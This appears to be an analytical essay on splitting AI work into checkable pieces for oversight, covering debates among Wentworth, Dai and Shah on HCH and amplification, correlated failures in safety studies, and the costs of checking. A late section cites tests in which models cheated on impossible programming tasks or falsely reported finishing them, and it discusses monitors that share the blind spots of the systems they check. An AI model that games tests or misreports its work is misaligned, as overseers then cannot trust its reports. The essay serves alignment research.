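People may judge every piece correctly and still combine the pieces wrongly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that research whether the next AI model is safe. Suppose ten studies find no sign that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each would miss such a model 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could mislead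 them all. If there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is badly wrong, the chance that all ten miss the problem is also about 5 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute say that existing oversight methods have no good way to handle such connections. They add that some pieces will still be hard to judge, such as how much evidence one experiment gives about a different model. Splitting helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and for this kind of research nobody knows how often they are.

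It is also hard to supervise how a model chooses the pieces. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model to delegate subtasks to copies of itself. It points out that the subtasks a model invents rarely have known correct answers, and that rewarding copies for solving them doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks to create. For example, a copy could record the prices in eight shops perfectly when the toolmaker needed to know about a ninth.

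### Wentworth's argument from companies

John Wentworth, who argued against such schemes in 2022, accepts that some work divides well, and he mentions production lines. But using decomposition as the main way to make AI safe would require people to keep splitting the problem into smaller parts, producing a very large number of subproblems. He argues that a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial could make the whole scheme fail. The risk of failure therefore grows with the number of subproblems.

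Some readers replied that large companies plainly achieve things no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people can do more than one person simply because they work a hundred times as many hours. These schemes depend on whether a group can still do more when nobody handles a large part of the problem.

His claim about the single subproblem is too strong for schemes that split up only the judging of answers. A subproblem that nobody can split does no harm if one model can solve it and people can check the answer. For example, a mathematical proof may be impossible to find in ten-minute pieces, but a computer can still check it line by line. The dangerous subproblems are those that people can neither split nor judge whole. A scheme can also limit the damage by rejecting what it can't check, as prover–estimator debate does, though developers then have no answer to use.

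Wentworth also doubts that people can easily supervise an expert who knows a field they don't. He compares this to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries.

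In another post, he argues that checking every piece may not be enough. Someone could check each logic gate in a computer and see nothing suspicious, even while the computer ran a malicious program. One reader replied that engineers often combine understandable parts into very complicated systems that people can still understand. This seems right when the parts have a meaning of their own. Knowing how many passengers a line would carry helps someone judge a transit plan, but they could learn almost nothing about a program from the state of one logic gate.

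### Do copies have the same problems as colleagues?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, thought Wentworth relied too much on intuitions about human institutions. Dai said economic theories of why firms exist, and of where markets go wrong, all depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear. Copies of one person would have no such conflicts, and an unlimited tree of them could devote any amount of labour to coordination.

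This applies to much of the economics of pay and monitoring, including work by Alchian and Demsetz and by Holmstrom and Milgrom. But several explanations of how firms divide jobs don't depend on conflicting interests. Specialists do worse in Dessein and Santos's model because some messages don't get through, and in Lindbeck and Snower's because each has learned only one step. In Loch's model, queues would form even if every clerk were unselfish.

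Wentworth answered that assigning credit is hard partly because people lack information, whatever their motives. If a transit plan fails, even a tree of well-meaning copies has to work out which of thousands of answers caused the failure. He added that prices help people make good decisions even when they share a goal, because prices carry information about costs.

Another participant gave an example from the Covid pandemic. The members of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out, until they agreed to estimate the risk of each activity and pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although they already trusted one another to report honestly, the charge saved much argument because each person could see from it how much a risk mattered to the rest.

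Dai accepted that such information is hard to obtain, but wasn't convinced that this difficulty would matter to a tree with unlimited free labour. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know why shared goals and free labour together wouldn't be enough. Wentworth answered partly from his own experience of startups with about 20 people, where most employees seemed to want the company to succeed but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

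He also thought that persuasive mistakes could spread through the tree. Someone near the bottom might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, the next person passes it up. Suppose a tree has a million people at the bottom, with five levels between them and the top, and one answer in 10,000 contains such a mistake. If each person in between passes on these mistakes 90 percent of the time, about 59 of the 100 reach the top. If they pass them on only 10 percent of the time, almost certainly none do. The most persuasive mistakes are therefore the most likely to reach the top, even if everyone in the tree is honest. Wentworth said he would be more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments, which would let them reject convincing but false claims.

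### How far size can help

Rohin Shah gave further reasons why a tree of AI copies might do better than an office. Office workers often don't share their employer's goals, while there would be less office politics among copies of a model trained to do the task. Developers could also work out an elaborate procedure for cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas each new employee has to learn an office's procedure. The tree could also be much larger than an office. After 100 rounds of iterated amplification with two subquestions each, the model would be imitating a group of about 2^100 workers, or more than a million trillion trillion.

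Wentworth found the point about procedures convincing, but said that if a scheme depends on it, testing it with people should be a priority. The size of the tree didn't persuade him, because the problems of real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah had conceded that the model would probably imitate so large a group poorly. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model was always slightly less accurate than the combination of person and copies it was imitating. Over 100 rounds, these small losses could multiply, as they do in a long chain of steps.

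The two men disagreed less about small teams of copies of the same person, as opposed to strangers who each work for ten minutes. Shah thought that a team of Shahs would do much better than one Shah, provided they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought the same of a few Wentworths, though he expected them to manage mainly by keeping the team small.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic about adding people to AI alignment research. He claims that alignment researchers don't "stack", so many researchers without the necessary insight can't replace one who has it. Kremer said something similar about mediocre copywriters. If Soares is right, a developer can't make up for a model's limited insight by running a million copies, even if they cooperate perfectly. The copies could still help with tasks where more attempts produce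 more results, such as running experiments or looking for errors.

### What holds firms back, and what holds AI back

Motivation is the reason that weakens most, since copies of a model don't get bored or quit.

Copies of a model have no reason to compete with one another for promotion, but training can create other incentive problems. It rewards answers that look good, so a model may learn goals that differ from its users', and every copy then has the same fault. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 percent of the time. A developer who rewards finished programs has much the same problem as an employer who pays for finished price tables and gets some that nobody has checked.

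The effort of designing an assembly line matters less when a company can copy one good procedure to a million AI agents. But someone still has to understand a new kind of question before dividing it into pieces.

Handoffs between copies of an AI system take less effort because each copy works the same way as the last one and can read its notes in seconds. A developer who only wants the work done can also reduce the loss of context by passing on the full record. This is harder when the purpose is human oversight, because a person who has to judge each piece without reading everything won't see some of the context. Better handoffs between AI systems don't solve that problem.

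The parts of the problem still depend on each other, no matter who works on them. The passenger forecast depends on the fare whether employees or copies prepare it. Copies can revise their answers many more times, which helps if someone notices that the answers conflict.

Checking becomes more of a bottleneck with AI than it is in firms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies can expand AI labour the way they expand industrial production, whereas human oversight grows slowly, so people will check a shrinking share of the work. In an office, a manager who wants a second opinion can get it from a different person. AI systems can also check one another, but a checker with the same weaknesses as the system it checks may miss the same mistakes while making the work appear well supervised.

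### Who would pay the difference?

Splitting an AI system's work into pieces that people can check can prevent mistakes and still cost too much to use. Suppose a task costs $100 undivided and $1,000 when split this way. If splitting reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the extra $900 is worth paying only if such a mistake would cost more than $60,000. If three-quarters of the harm falls on other people, the company using the system gains only when the total harm exceeds $240,000. The company may also lose customers to a competitor that skips the checks.

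The cost is easier to bear if it comes only in training. If human feedback accounts for 5 percent of the cost of developing a model, making the feedback ten times as expensive would raise the total by 45 percent, but the developer would pay this only once and could spread it over every later use. Iterated amplification and debate can both limit the extra cost to training, because the finished model can answer without a tree or an opponent. But people then lose the chance to inspect how it reached each answer, and have to trust that it still behaves as it did under supervision.

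Training with debate has its own drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues had to make each update to the model four times smaller to keep training stable, and half of the examples taught the model to criticise rather than to solve problems. The model took longer to reach its best accuracy, though it then stayed near that level for longer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production. The closest example may be in mathematics. Li and colleagues note that developers have trained models on a large scale by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Such training can pay for itself by making the model better at mathematics, so nobody has to subsidise it for safety.

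Elsewhere, the extra money could come from customers who need reliable work, or from developers who are liable for the harm their systems cause. In the example above, making the company liable for all of the harm would lower the threshold at which checking pays for itself from $240,000 back to $60,000. The reader who defended systems built from understandable parts thought such schemes could work, but that equally powerful systems nobody can inspect might be much easier to build.
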